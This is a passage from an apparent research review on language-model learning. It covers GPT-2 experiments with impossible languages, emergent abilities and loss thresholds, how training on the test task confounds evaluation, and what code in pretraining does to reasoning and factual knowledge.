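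where H is entropy, the average surprisal under the true probabilities. A perfect learner would reach the same loss on both, so any gap comes from the learner. The random shuffle is an exception because nobody can undo it. It adds up to log₂(n!) bits to a sentence of n tokens, which for nine tokens is about 2 bits each and enough to quadruple the perplexity of even a perfect learner. Its high perplexity is therefore no evidence of a human-like bias.

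English had the lowest perplexity throughout training. The random shuffle had the highest, followed by the fixed shuffles and then the local ones, which were easier when the groups were smaller. The reversed languages came much closer to their control, an English text with the same marker inserted, and the differences were minimal for the counting rules. In a more sensitive test of the counting rules, however, GPT-2 predicted the verb's ending more confidently when it came right after the verb than four tokens or words later. A longer warm-up did not change the ranking, and the main findings held after the network's explicit information about word position was removed.

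Kallini and colleagues attribute the preference to locality, the tendency of words that predict each other to appear close together. Locality would explain why larger shuffling groups are harder and why reversal, which keeps neighbours together, is easy. But locality differs from the hierarchical structure that Chomsky's side considers essential.

### Why replications in other languages disagree

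Two groups extended the experiment to other languages in 2025 and reached opposite conclusions. Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *Anything Goes?*, first repeated it on 10 million words of the same English corpus, a tenth of the original size. The languages ranked in the same order as before (a Spearman rank correlation of 1). They then trained GPT-2 on 12 languages, using translations of the same sentences to keep the content equal. In 11 of them, the real language had a lower average perplexity than every scrambled version at every checkpoint. The exception was Italian, where swapping neighbouring tokens gave a slightly lower perplexity, but the difference was not statistically significant. Late in training, some of the gaps in French, Italian and Portuguese also became too small to be significant.

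*Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (Ziv, Lan and Chemla, 2025) trained GPT-2 on nine languages and found that it usually learned the scrambled version as easily as the real one, and sometimes more easily. It used the same batch size and number of steps as Kallini and colleagues, and about 90 million tokens per language, so neither training budget nor corpus size is likely to explain why the two studies disagree. The studies differed in several other ways, and no experiment has yet changed these one at a time.

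The choice of scrambles probably explains part of it. One of Ziv and colleagues' six rules shuffles the whole sentence. The others swap neighbouring tokens, swap the first and third tokens, reverse all or part of the sentence, or move a verb marker three tokens along. Most of these resemble the rules for which Kallini and colleagues and Yang and colleagues also found small gaps. With gaps this small, the number of runs matters too. Kallini and colleagues used five seeds and Yang and colleagues three. Ziv and colleagues report about 81 GPU-hours at roughly an hour per run, enough for only one run on each of their 81 datasets, so some of the reversals could be noise.

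Tokenization may also explain why the studies disagree. Ziv and colleagues split their text at spaces, so every token is a whole word and scrambling leaves words intact. In the other two studies, tokens can be pieces of words, and a shuffle can separate "he" from "lf" in "bookshelf". That breaks up some of the most predictable sequences in the text, which would make scrambled languages harder to learn for reasons unrelated to grammar. Consistent with this explanation, the two studies with word pieces found a preference for real languages and the one with whole words did not. But Ziv and colleagues also used Wikipedia, while the others used mixtures with a lot of spoken language, so the difference in corpus could explain the results just as well.

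Neither group found that perplexity passes the stricter test of separating all real languages from all impossible ones. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, for example, real Russian, Turkish and Arabic had higher perplexity than English shuffled in groups of three. A simple classifier given the perplexities told real from impossible languages only moderately well, with an F1 score of 0.75 out of 1. Ziv and colleagues found that perplexity varied much more from one real language to another than between a language and its scrambled versions. They conclude that GPT-2 lacks the human bias, while Yang and colleagues interpret their own result as a weak bias in the human direction.

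Perplexity can also make an unattested language look easier to learn than a real one. Yang and colleagues changed only the order of words within noun phrases in four languages, including into two orders that no known language uses, such as "books three the interesting". Perplexity fell slightly below that of the real languages. They suspect this happened because real word order has exceptions, such as "a beautiful five days", and removing them made the text more predictable. When they instead used minimal pairs to test whether each model preferred its own language's order, models trained on real languages did better than those trained on the two unattested orders.

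### Bowers's evidence and the replies

The only experiment that Chomsky's side had cited was by Jeff Mitchell and Jeffrey Bowers, who in 2020 trained recurrent networks on unnatural languages, including one with partly reversed sentences. The networks still made verbs agree with their subjects with high accuracy. For Chomsky's side, a network that masters a language no child could learn is a poor model of a child, regardless of its learning curve.

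Kallini and colleagues reply that one study of recurrent networks can't settle what language models in general can learn. Their partial reversal was inspired by the 2020 experiment, but it used a transformer and a different corpus, so it is not a direct replication. The results don't contradict each other. Mitchell and Bowers measured whether a network eventually gets agreement right, while Kallini and colleagues measured how well a network predicts text at each stage of training. GPT-2 learned the counting rules, though less well than the natural one. Kallini and colleagues also found that GPT-2 tracked the subject's number with the same internal mechanism in all three cases, and that the mechanism was in place earlier for the natural rule.

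The remaining disagreement is about what would count as a human-like bias. Chomsky's claim is about languages that people cannot acquire at all, but GPT-2 learned every rule-governed language it was tested on in these studies, at least to some degree. Kallini and colleagues treat slower learning as evidence of a shared preference, and they invite critics to propose impossible languages that would be a better test.

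## Abilities that appear suddenly with scale

Most of the grammar studies used small models, but in 2022 a group of researchers, mostly at Google, reported that many abilities, from three-digit addition to answering exam questions, are absent in small language models and appear abruptly in large ones. Later experiments moved the point at which several of these abilities appear without making the models larger.

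### The 2022 claim

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. The score stays near chance up to some scale and then rises well above chance, so extrapolating from smaller models would not have predicted the rise. They collected their examples from published results. The table gives the scale at which some of the abilities first appeared.

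| Test | Model family | Parameters | Training compute (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2 × 10²² |
| Arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers | LaMDA | 68 billion | 10²³ |
| MMLU, all 57 topics | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, 26 topics | Gopher | 280 billion | 5 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, 30 topics | Chinchilla | 70 billion | 5 × 10²³ |
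| Whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

Many developers trained all the models in a family on the same number of tokens. Training compute is about 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, so within such a family compute rises in proportion to size, and a plot of scores against compute looks like a plot against size. Comparing different families, such as Gopher and Chinchilla, can separate the effects of size and compute, but the families also differ in corpus, tokenizer and settings.

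The 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM scored above chance on 14 of the more than 200 tasks in BIG-Bench on which GPT-3 and the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA, both larger and trained with more compute, were near chance. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data or the way PaLM splits numbers into digits could be responsible, but they note that no study had tested each difference because that would take too much compute. They also say that the scale at which an ability appears is not fixed, a caveat that later summaries of the paper often leave out.

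The scoring method can also produce a jump. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵. Increasing p from 0.5 to 0.9 therefore raises the score from 3% to 59%. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that emergence is mostly an artefact of such all-or-nothing scoring. Wei and colleagues had already found that on six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the correct answer fell in models whose scores were still flat. They doubted that scoring was the whole explanation, because scores also jump on multiple-choice tests, where each answer is a single choice.

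### Loss in place of size

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) removed most of the differences between model families by training their own models. They trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 3, 3 and 2.5 trillion tokens respectively, using the same English and Chinese corpus, tokenizer and type of network. They tested a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens on 12 tasks, six in each language.

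The scores of all three models fell on a single curve for each task when plotted against pretraining loss, but on most tasks they did not when plotted against compute. The checkpoints came from unfinished runs, whose learning rate had not fully decayed, so Du and colleagues also trained 28 models of 300 million to 6 billion parameters to completion, on 33 to 500 billion tokens each. The scores of these models also largely fell on common curves when plotted against loss.

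On eight tasks, including trivia questions and reading comprehension, scores rose steadily from the start. On the other four (MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K), all three models stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2 and then improved. The 28 shorter runs stayed near chance on all four. Some of these runs trained models with 6 billion parameters on up to 250 billion tokens, so whether a model of that size improves on these tasks can depend on how long it trains.

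A threshold in loss looks like a threshold in size whenever a family's training length is fixed. The loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, with the corrected constants, can illustrate this, although it describes a different corpus. Setting L = 2.2 and solving for N gives

N = [A / (2.2 − E − B/D^β)]^(1/α),

which is 2.7 billion parameters for D = 300 billion tokens and 1.3 billion for D = 3 trillion. Two families with the same underlying threshold would therefore seem to acquire the ability at sizes that differ by a factor of two.

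The jumps on MMLU and C-Eval remained when Du and colleagues switched to two continuous scores, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score. The Brier score is the sum over the options of the squared difference between the model's probability and the truth (1 for the correct option, 0 for the rest). On a four-option question, giving each option a probability of one quarter yields (3/4)² + 3 × (1/4)² = 0.75, while always answering A with certainty yields 1.5 on average. A model that goes from always answering A to giving every option equal probability halves its Brier score without learning any answers, so a smooth improvement down to 0.75 is not evidence that an ability is growing gradually.

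Du and colleagues acknowledge that losses on different corpora, or with different tokenizers, are not comparable. A tokenizer that cuts text into longer pieces leaves fewer but harder predictions, which raises the loss per token. The threshold of 2.2 therefore applies only to their setup. They also could not check it on other model families, because even the largest Pythia model performs at chance on MMLU and GSM8K, and LLaMA's developers released no checkpoints.

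The single curve also depends on holding the corpus fixed. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) compares two series of models with the same architecture but different mixtures of training text, and finds that models with equal validation loss can score differently on MMLU. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) changes the corpus, tokenizer and architecture one at a time and examines how a model's loss on one text relates to its loss on another. This relation changes a lot with the corpus but little with the tokenizer or architecture.

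### How regularly scores follow loss

Du and colleagues suggest comparing models from different corpora by their loss on a shared public text, adjusted for vocabulary size. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) show that the choice of text can determine the result. They reanalysed models that another group had trained on either C4, a web corpus, or RedPajama, a mixture of sources. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, the RedPajama models scored better at a given loss when loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models scored better when it was measured on programming code. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, the two groups followed the same curve when loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models scored better at a given loss when it was measured on code.

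Researchers often forecast a large model's score y from its validation loss L with a curve such as

y = a·e^(cL) + b,

which is a straight line once the loss has been exponentiated. Lourie and colleagues checked how well this worked on the 46 tasks in the same data. Only 18 of them, or 39%, followed the line closely. On the other 28, scores jumped, fell as loss improved, changed direction, scattered widely or showed no trend.

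The trend can also change when the corpus and the task stay the same. Lourie and colleagues compared two studies' results on ten shared tasks, using loss on C4 for both. On a common-sense test, scores rose and fell as loss improved in one study but followed a clean curve in the other. The studies differed in details such as architecture, question format and the number of answer options. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one study showed no visible trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. The same problem could affect some of the 28 irregular tasks, so the 39% figure is better evidence that irregular scaling is common than of how common it is.

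Other results are more favourable to forecasting. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fits accuracy directly to training compute, without using loss, and finds it predictable. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes a similar law with only two parameters, which holds for a single training recipe on tasks where the models are already above chance. These conditions explain much of the disagreement. Lourie and colleagues compared across recipes, and several of their irregular tasks require predicting the jump itself.

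### Training on the test task

Training corpora also differ in how closely they resemble a test. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) uses "training on the test task" for any use of knowledge about the tests during training. A developer might add exam-style questions and answers to the pretraining corpus, or choose among corpora by the benchmark scores of models trained on them. This differs from contamination, in which the test questions themselves get into the corpus. Developers' reports began to mention such practices in late 2023. For example, Qwen 1.5's developers included instruction data in pretraining, and Llama 3's developers chose their data mixture using benchmark results.

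Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues took 56 released models of 70 million to 70 billion parameters and divided them at November 2023. They then fitted accuracy A with the regression

A = r + s·max(0, log C − c) + θR.

Here r is the accuracy of guessing, c is the point on the compute scale where accuracy starts to rise above r, and s is the slope of that rise. R is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average advantage of newer models at equal compute. This advantage was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

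Retraining all the models on the same data would have been too expensive, and the developers of most recent models had not published their data. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues instead gave every model the same extra training on the task. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests (30 million tokens), and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems (200 million tokens), with three passes over each set. Older models improved far more than newer ones, and the difference between the generations disappeared. On MMLU, θ fell to −0.5 points. It rose only to +0.5 when they gave the newer models the best of five learning rates and the older ones a standard setting.

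Fine-tuning only some of the older models on task data also produced the gap artificially, giving those models about the same advantage that newer models had. Fine-tuning all the older models afterwards removed it.

The most informative check changed the question format. MMLU normally lists four options and asks for a letter. In a cloze test, the model sees only the question, and its answer is the option to which it assigns the highest probability as a continuation. With cloze scoring, newer models had no significant advantage on MMLU. The benchmarks ARC and HellaSwag, which normally use cloze scoring, showed no gap between older and newer models until the researchers rewrote them as lettered questions. The newer models' lead on MMLU therefore came mainly from being better at lettered questions, and memorised test answers are an unlikely explanation.

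### What equal fine-tuning can hide

This is good evidence that the older models lacked something that could be taught with little data. Thirty million tokens is a tiny fraction of the 300 billion or more that these models processed in pretraining. But the newer models may still have been better in other respects.

GSM8K has no equivalent of the cloze test. Fine-tuning on several hundred thousand mathematics problems teaches a model both what an answer should look like and mathematics itself. It could therefore hide any extra mathematics the newer models learned in pretraining by teaching it to the older ones. The estimate is also imprecise. In a version of the analysis that separates the effect of task training from everything else, the newer models' remaining advantage on GSM8K is 0.0 points with a standard error of 3.2, so the data are compatible with a 6-point advantage for either the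 newer or the older models.

Comparing models at equal compute can also hide differences in how efficiently they use it. Newer models tend to be smaller and to train on far more tokens than is optimal for their compute. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues point out that Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, closely matches the largest Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, on a similar amount of compute. The loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues would give Llama 3 a loss of 2.02 and Llama 2 a loss of 1.96. If that difference holds for these models, Llama 3 must have had some other advantage, such as better data, to match Llama 2. Equal scores after fine-tuning may therefore reflect both a real improvement and a less efficient use of compute.

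The adjustment assumes that after enough task data, a model's earlier exposure to the task no longer matters. Results on five harder benchmarks suggest that this holds only when the fine-tuning data match the test well. The gap between model generations vanished on two of them, GPQA and MuSR, and was no longer significant on a third. It shrank by only 19% on MMLU Pro, which has ten options per question, and by 33% on hard competition mathematics. Cutting MMLU Pro to four options, as in the fine-tuning data, reduced the remaining gap from 2.4 to 1.6 points, which was not significant. A poor match therefore explains part of the remaining gap, but there could also be a real difference between the generations.

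Models may also differ in how much they gain from the same fine-tuning. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares models that differ only in weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero during pretraining. Some models had similar pretraining loss but performed differently after fine-tuning, and the weight decay value that gave the lowest loss did not always give the best fine-tuned performance. A fine-tuned score therefore partly reflects how adaptable a model is.

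Controlled re-pretraining could settle much of this. It would involve training one architecture on two corpora of equal size, one with task-like data and one without, and fine-tuning both resulting models. The regression can't replace that experiment, because released models differ in much more than their age.

### How fine-tuning moves the jump

The same fine-tuning, on 64,000 practice questions, lowered the compute at which the older models' MMLU scores rose above chance from about 10²² FLOPs (the compute of Pythia's 6.9-billion-parameter model) to about 6 × 10²⁰ (that of the 410-million-parameter model). A straight line fitted to accuracy against the logarithm of compute also explained 95% of the variation, up from 63%. Without fine-tuning, switching to the Brier score did not remove the jump, but cloze scoring gave smoother curves. A good part of the sudden improvement on MMLU therefore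 comes from gaining the ability to answer by letter.

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found the same shift in a setting with fewer confounds. They used checkpoints of three OpenLLaMA models, with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, and plotted accuracy against pretraining loss. Fine-tuning moved the jump to higher losses, that is, to weaker models. The shift was the same for all three sizes at equal loss, and it grew with the number of fine-tuning examples n. They modelled the loss at which the jump occurs as

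E(n) = k·(log n)^a + c

and extrapolated back to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. On four benchmarks, this predicted the unassisted jump to within 0.1 in loss, and in some cases it did so from models with a quarter of the compute needed to reach it.

*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces fine-tuning with hints of varying strength. Accuracy rises smoothly with the amount of help, even in models that score near zero without any. A forecast based on these curves had a median error of 4.3 percentage points for the largest model, compared with 21 for an ordinary scaling law. In both studies, models below a jump already differed in ways that their unassisted scores could not show.

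### Jumps that depend on the random seed

Most scaling curves have one training run at each size, so a jump between two sizes could come from differences between the runs rather than from size. Zhao and colleagues found that scores in their 80-seed grammar experiments split between 0% and high values, and they found similar splits in arithmetic. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, with 200 seeds for each size. At many sizes, the runs formed two clusters, one that could handle the longer numbers and one that mostly could not. As size grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common score, which a single run is most likely to show, jumped.

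There was still a minimum size. No one-layer model succeeded on the longer numbers, however wide it was, and strong runs first appeared at three layers. But larger models were needed before most runs succeeded, so someone who trained one model per size would probably have overestimated this minimum.

The clusters also appeared on MMLU. Training hundreds of large models from scratch was too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5, a released model, randomly reinitialized its last attention layer and output layer, and trained it further on news text mixed with MMLU-style questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. With 5% questions, most runs of the 500-million-parameter version scored near zero. With 10% questions, some runs still scored near zero while others scored 25% or more. With more than 20% questions, all runs scored around chance or better. The 1.5-billion-parameter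 version consistently scored around chance or better with 10% questions.

The runs near zero had failed to produce answers in the required format, which fits the evidence from cloze tests. The clusters remained when the researchers measured loss on the answers, so all-or-nothing scoring was not the cause. By contrast, the distribution of loss on the training text across the 80 runs had a single smooth peak. This complicates the finding that models with equal pretraining loss have equal abilities, because near a threshold the seed may determine which ability a model has. However, the researchers reset two layers of a trained model instead of pretraining each model independently, and the variation between fully separate runs could be larger or smaller.

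Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied complete pretraining runs of Pythia models at five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each. In one task, the model had to continue a sequence of numbers that had already appeared in the prompt. Some of the smallest models had not learned this by the end of training, while all the models with 160 or 410 million parameters had. The point at which models learned the task varied widely between seeds, but larger models learned it earlier on average. All the models were trained on the same number of tokens, so the small models that failed might have learned the task with longer training.

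Baherwani and colleagues also studied what changes at the jump. They took the checkpoint just before a model learned the task and replaced the attention patterns of up to 16 heads with those from the checkpoint just after. This recovered most of the improvement, even though the rest of the network was unchanged. In synthetic tasks, where they knew which earlier tokens mattered, longer inputs made the right pattern harder to find, and steering attention towards it removed the long plateau before learning. Wider models with more heads learned faster, possibly because each extra head gives the model another chance to find the pattern. However, these are elementary abilities in models with under a billion parameters, and no one has run a comparable number of seeds at the sizes where Wei and colleagues saw jumps.

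Seeds may matter less at those sizes. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how much word probabilities differed between models with different seeds during training. The models first became more alike, then diverged sharply. Only the larger models later converged again, and they did so slowly. But predictions for rare words and for content words such as nouns converged less reliably than those for common function words, and many benchmark questions depend on rare words.

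## Does code improve reasoning? Released models compared with retrained ones

The original GPT-3 seemed to lack chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, but later models had this ability. In December 2022, three researchers suggested that models learn it from computer code in their training data. Developers now routinely include code, which made up 4.5% of Llama 2's pretraining data and 17% of Llama 3's. Experiments that train models from scratch with and without code support a narrower claim. They show that code helps with arithmetic and producing formal notation but often weakens a model's knowledge of facts and language.

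### Evidence from released models

The suggestion that code improves reasoning came from Fu, Peng and Khot (2022), who compared OpenAI's models with one another and with Google's PaLM. Interconnects' *Code* quotes their evidence. The original GPT-3, which did not train on code, could not do chain-of-thought reasoning. A later version, tuned to follow instructions, could do it only poorly, so they doubted that instruction tuning was the source of the ability and called code the "number one suspect". PaLM, with 5% code in its training data, could do it, as could code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model trained on both text and code.

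Interconnects calls this evidence circumstantial, and Fu and colleagues also left the question open. The models differed in much more than code. Code-davinci-002 had also been instruction-tuned, and according to *Reading Notes of How does GPT Obtain its Ability?*, it probably did not start from the original GPT-3. PaLM had three times as many parameters as GPT-3 and a different corpus.

*CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) is a larger comparison, which ran seven experiments from cognitive psychology on 35 models. It found that fine-tuning on code did not necessarily improve behaviour, in an analysis that accounted for some models being fine-tuned versions of the same one. But the experiments measured traits such as willingness to take risks as well as reasoning, so the result does not directly contradict the earlier suggestion.

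Neither comparison could isolate the effect of code. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2025) point out in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* that many developers do not disclose their data or settings. Some released pairs of models do differ mainly in code, such as Llama 2 and Code Llama, but Meta made Code Llama by training Llama 2 further on code. If Code Llama does better, the extra training could be the reason. If it does no better, it may have forgotten some of what it learned from text, offsetting a gain from the code. Such pairs also can't show how the effect changes with the amount of code.

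### A first experiment with unequal training

In *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?*, Ma, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained CodePanGu, a 2.6-billion-parameter model, on about 100 GB of mainly Chinese text and 50 GB of Python code. They compared it with two existing PanGu models trained on text alone. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Test | Text, 2.6B | Text, 13B | Text and code, 2.6B |
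|---|---|---|---|
| Logic questions | 36.4 | 45.5 | 40.9 |
| Chinese judicial exam | 27.0 | 27.0 | 28.7 |
| Science questions | 45.9 | 45.2 | 46.1 |
| Analogies | 32.2 | 35.5 | 36.1 |
| Whether code answers a question | 47.0 | 46.9 | 50.5 |

CodePanGu beat the text model of the same size on all five tests, but some of the leads are tiny. The three logic scores match 8, 10 and 9 correct answers out of 22, so its lead there is probably a single question. Ma and colleagues report almost no harm to other tasks, but on a reading comprehension test, the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones fell from 15.3% to 8.7%. Accuracy also fell by 1 to 2 points on two tests of whether one sentence follows from another.

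The models' corpora also differed in size. Petty and colleagues put PanGu's at about 26.5 billion tokens and CodePanGu's at about 42 billion. The two models had different numbers of attention heads and slightly different optimizer settings, and CodePanGu's vocabulary was three times as large. The comparison was additive and had no control trained on extra text, so the extra training could account for CodePanGu's small advantage.

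When Ma and colleagues added worked chain-of-thought reasoning steps to the prompts, the text model gained 22.8 points on science questions and 37.3 on analogies, while CodePanGu gained 24.2 and 36.7. Training on code therefore made little difference to how well the models used the steps. It could still help a model write such steps itself, which this test did not require.

### Replacing text or adding to it

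Petty and colleagues trained 374-million-parameter models on mixtures of web text and code from GitHub, with five seeds for each mixture. They used two designs. In the competitive design, every model trained on 132 billion tokens, and code replaced between 0% and 90% of the text. In the additive design, every model got the full 132 billion tokens of text, with code on top. If code makes up a share m of the mixture, the total is then

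D = 132 billion / (1 − m),

which reaches 264 billion tokens at m = 50%. For each additive mixture, they also trained a text-only model on the same total number of tokens.

The two designs can give opposite answers even when both are correct. Suppose four models get these invented scores:

| Training tokens | Score |
|---|---|
| 66 billion text, 66 billion code | 58 |
| 132 billion text | 60 |
| 132 billion text, 132 billion code | 62 |
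| 264 billion text | 64 |

Replacing half the text with code lowers the score by 2 points, while adding an equal amount of code to the text raises it by 2. The first comparison matters to a developer with a fixed compute budget, and the second to one who has run out of text. In the text-only control (last row), adding the same amount of text instead of code raises the score by 4 points.

### What improved and what got worse

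The clearest gains in the real experiments came on COGS-vf, a task in which a model translates an English sentence into a logical formula. For "A hedgehog ate the cake", the formula must mark the hedgehog as the eater and the cake as the thing eaten. Petty and colleagues fine-tuned each model on this task and then tested it on combinations missing from the fine-tuning data. For example, a phrase such as "on the mat" would describe only objects during fine-tuning, then describe the subject of a test sentence.

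On these structural examples, a straight line fitted to the scores rises by 14.7 points between 0% and 100% code in the competitive design and by 16.5 points in the additive one. Additive mixtures stop at 50% code, so the additive gain within the tested range is about 8 points. The models with code also beat text-only models trained on the same number of tokens, so longer training does not explain the result. On the original COGS task, which has more complicated formulas, accuracy on structural examples stayed near zero.

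Code contains many nested brackets, so Petty et al. checked whether it had simply taught the models to write well-formed formulas. Training with code made almost no difference to whether the brackets in the models' answers balanced. They conclude that the models trained with code had become better at working out which word fills which role.

Accuracy on multiple-choice arithmetic also rose with the share of code, especially for numbers with more digits. In the competitive design, accuracy peaked at 40% to 50% code and then tended to fall.

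Performance fell in both designs on other tasks, including general knowledge questions, finding the shared meaning of related word parts, understanding implied answers, and reasoning about fantasy situations. Accuracy also fell on turning active sentences into passive ones, one of the grammar tests that Mueller and colleagues gave to transformers in 2022. The models in the additive design all trained on the same amount of text, so a shortage of text can't explain their losses. Petty and colleagues suspect that text's share of the training data matters as well as its amount.

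To test whether code helps overall, Petty and colleagues fitted a line relating performance to code share for each of the remaining BIG-Bench tasks, leaving out those about programming. They then shuffled the code shares at random to see what slopes chance would produce. For multiple-choice tasks in the competitive design, the real slopes varied more than chance would explain (p = 0.0002), and their upper quartile was higher (p = 0.005). The average slope did not differ significantly from chance (p = 0.10). They conclude that code tends to improve performance, but this test mainly shows that it helps some tasks a lot.

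### Does it matter when a model gets the code?

Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025), in *To Code, or Not to Code?*, trained 64 models of 470 million or 2.8 billion parameters. In one experiment, they trained the smaller model on 200 billion tokens with six shares of code. The mixture with 25% code had the highest average score on 11 tests of reasoning, 3.4% above text alone in relative terms (a score of 50 would become 51.7). Reasoning held up until code reached 75% of the mixture, but with code alone it was 18.3% worse. Factual knowledge fell by 3.4% at 25% code and by 31% at 75%, which agrees with the losses that Petty and colleagues found.

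The order of training had a larger effect than the share of code. The next table compares 470-million-parameter models, each trained on 400 billion tokens. The text in the second stage included 10% code.

| Training | Code overall | Reasoning, relative to text only |
|---|---|---|
| Half code throughout | 50% | +3.2% |
| Half code for 200 billion tokens, then text | 30% | +8.2% |
| Only code for 200 billion tokens, then text | 55% | +8.8% |

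The first and last models trained on nearly the same amount of code, but the one that finished on text gained much more. These comparisons are compute-matched, so longer training doesn't explain the gain. Training in two stages might explain part of it, because the text-only model trained in a single run. Training a text-only model in the same two stages would show how much of the gain depends on code.

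On factual knowledge, the model that began on the half-code mixture and then switched to text did 4.1% better than the text-only model. The result for the model that began on code alone is less clear, because one set of percentages in the paper puts it about 14% below the text-only model and another implies that they were level.

Aryabumi and colleagues also tested code at the end of training. They took the model whose initial training data was half code and trained it on another 40 billion tokens from high-quality sources, while the learning rate fell towards zero. When 20% of these tokens were code, reasoning improved by 3.6% and knowledge of facts by 10.1%. Without code, reasoning did not improve and knowledge improved by 3.1%. So a small amount of code late in training appears to improve even knowledge of facts, although a large share from the start harms it.

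The quality of the code mattered too. Replacing a tenth of an all-code corpus with verified Python problems improved reasoning by 9%, but the model would still score below a text-only one. The problems came to only 3.2 billion tokens, so the model must have trained on them about six times.

These results do not settle the original suggestion about chain-of-thought reasoning. The 11 reasoning tests include completing sentences and working out what a pronoun refers to, which are quite different from solving a problem in many steps. Petty and colleagues note that their models are too small to show abilities that appear only with billions of parameters. Aryabumi and colleagues also tested models with 2.8 billion parameters, still far fewer than GPT-3 has, and again found that the two-stage models beat the one trained on half code throughout, by 6% to 7% on natural language tasks.

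### Which properties of code help

If code does improve reasoning, the usual explanation is that programs are logical and unambiguous. Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* by fine-tuning existing models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on altered code. Across 3,331 experiments, damaging the code's structure generally lowered performance more than damaging its meaning, especially on mathematics and programming. Pseudocode and flowcharts could work as well as real code. Code with misleading comments also stayed competitive if its surface patterns were kept, so the models may be learning more from regular structure than from correct logic.

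This evidence comes from fine-tuning already pretrained models, and the effects could differ in pretraining. The code and text examples also came from different sources, so differences between those two groups may partly reflect example quality. The comparisons among altered versions of the same code are more reliable. *Not All Code Is Equal* (Twist, Yang and colleagues, 2026) likewise objects that most studies treat code as one generic ingredient, and it examines code's structural complexity instead.

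### A regression over 92 models

Because retraining is expensive, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, studied 92 released models with 11 million to 110 billion parameters. They recorded each model's size, number of training tokens, architecture and data mixture, and trained a regression built from decision trees to predict its scores on 12 benchmarks from these.

Adding the architecture and data features to size and training tokens lowered the average prediction error by 3% to 28%, depending on the benchmark. The largest improvement was on Lambada, where a model has to supply the last word of a passage. The error there fell from 9.5 to 6.9 percentage points. On HumanEval, a programming test, it fell from 8.1 to 6.9 points.

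The share of code was one of the most useful features. Models trained on more than 20% to 25% code tended to do better on HumanEval and worse on tests of language and common sense, so Liu and colleagues estimate that 15% to 25% code gives a good balance between the two. This range includes the 25% that Aryabumi and colleagues found best, but their figure was for reasoning alone. For language tasks alone, the regression suggests only about 8% code. Training on 15% to 25% code therefore means somewhat worse language scores in return for better programming.

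Liu et al. checked their estimates by training 460-million-parameter models on 10 billion tokens each. Going from 10% to 25% code lowered the loss on HumanEval solutions from 1.53 to 1.33 and raised the loss on Lambada from 3.41 to 3.43. This supports the trade-off, though the change on Lambada is small and could be noise. The runs stopped a tenth of the way through their learning rate schedule, so the mixtures could rank differently by the end of a full run.

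### What the correlations cannot establish

A feature can help predict scores without affecting them. Released models trained on a lot of code include programming models such as CodeGen, whose developers had different goals and used less ordinary text. Newer general models also tend to be trained on more code than older ones, as well as on better-filtered text and, as the results on MMLU and GSM8K suggested, more task-like data. The regression omits many of these differences, so its estimate of the effect of code may include some of their effects.

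Its architecture results include a likely example. After controlling for size and training tokens and correcting for publication bias, Liu and colleagues found that models with grouped-query attention scored 3.4 points higher than other models. Grouped-query attention reduces the memory a model needs when it generates text, and there is little reason to expect it to raise accuracy. It is common in recent models, so the higher scores probably come from newer models' better training.

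The sample is also limited because it includes few large models, developers choose which models to release, and the documentation often omits details of the data mixture. Liu and colleagues accept that causal claims need experiments and present the regression as a way to decide which ones to run. It suits that purpose well because testing every combination of the 92 models' design choices would be far too expensive.

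### Do results about data hold under another recipe?

Retraining experiments are also limited, because they usually compare corpora under one architecture and one set of training settings. A different architecture or different settings might change which corpus does best.

Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) built *DataComp-LM*, a benchmark that compares corpora while keeping the training recipe fixed at each of five scales. They compared ten ways of curating training data, using models of 412 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Scores at 6.9 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.84 with scores at 412 million and 0.98 with scores at 2.8 billion. Small models can therefore give a good idea of which corpus will work best for larger ones.

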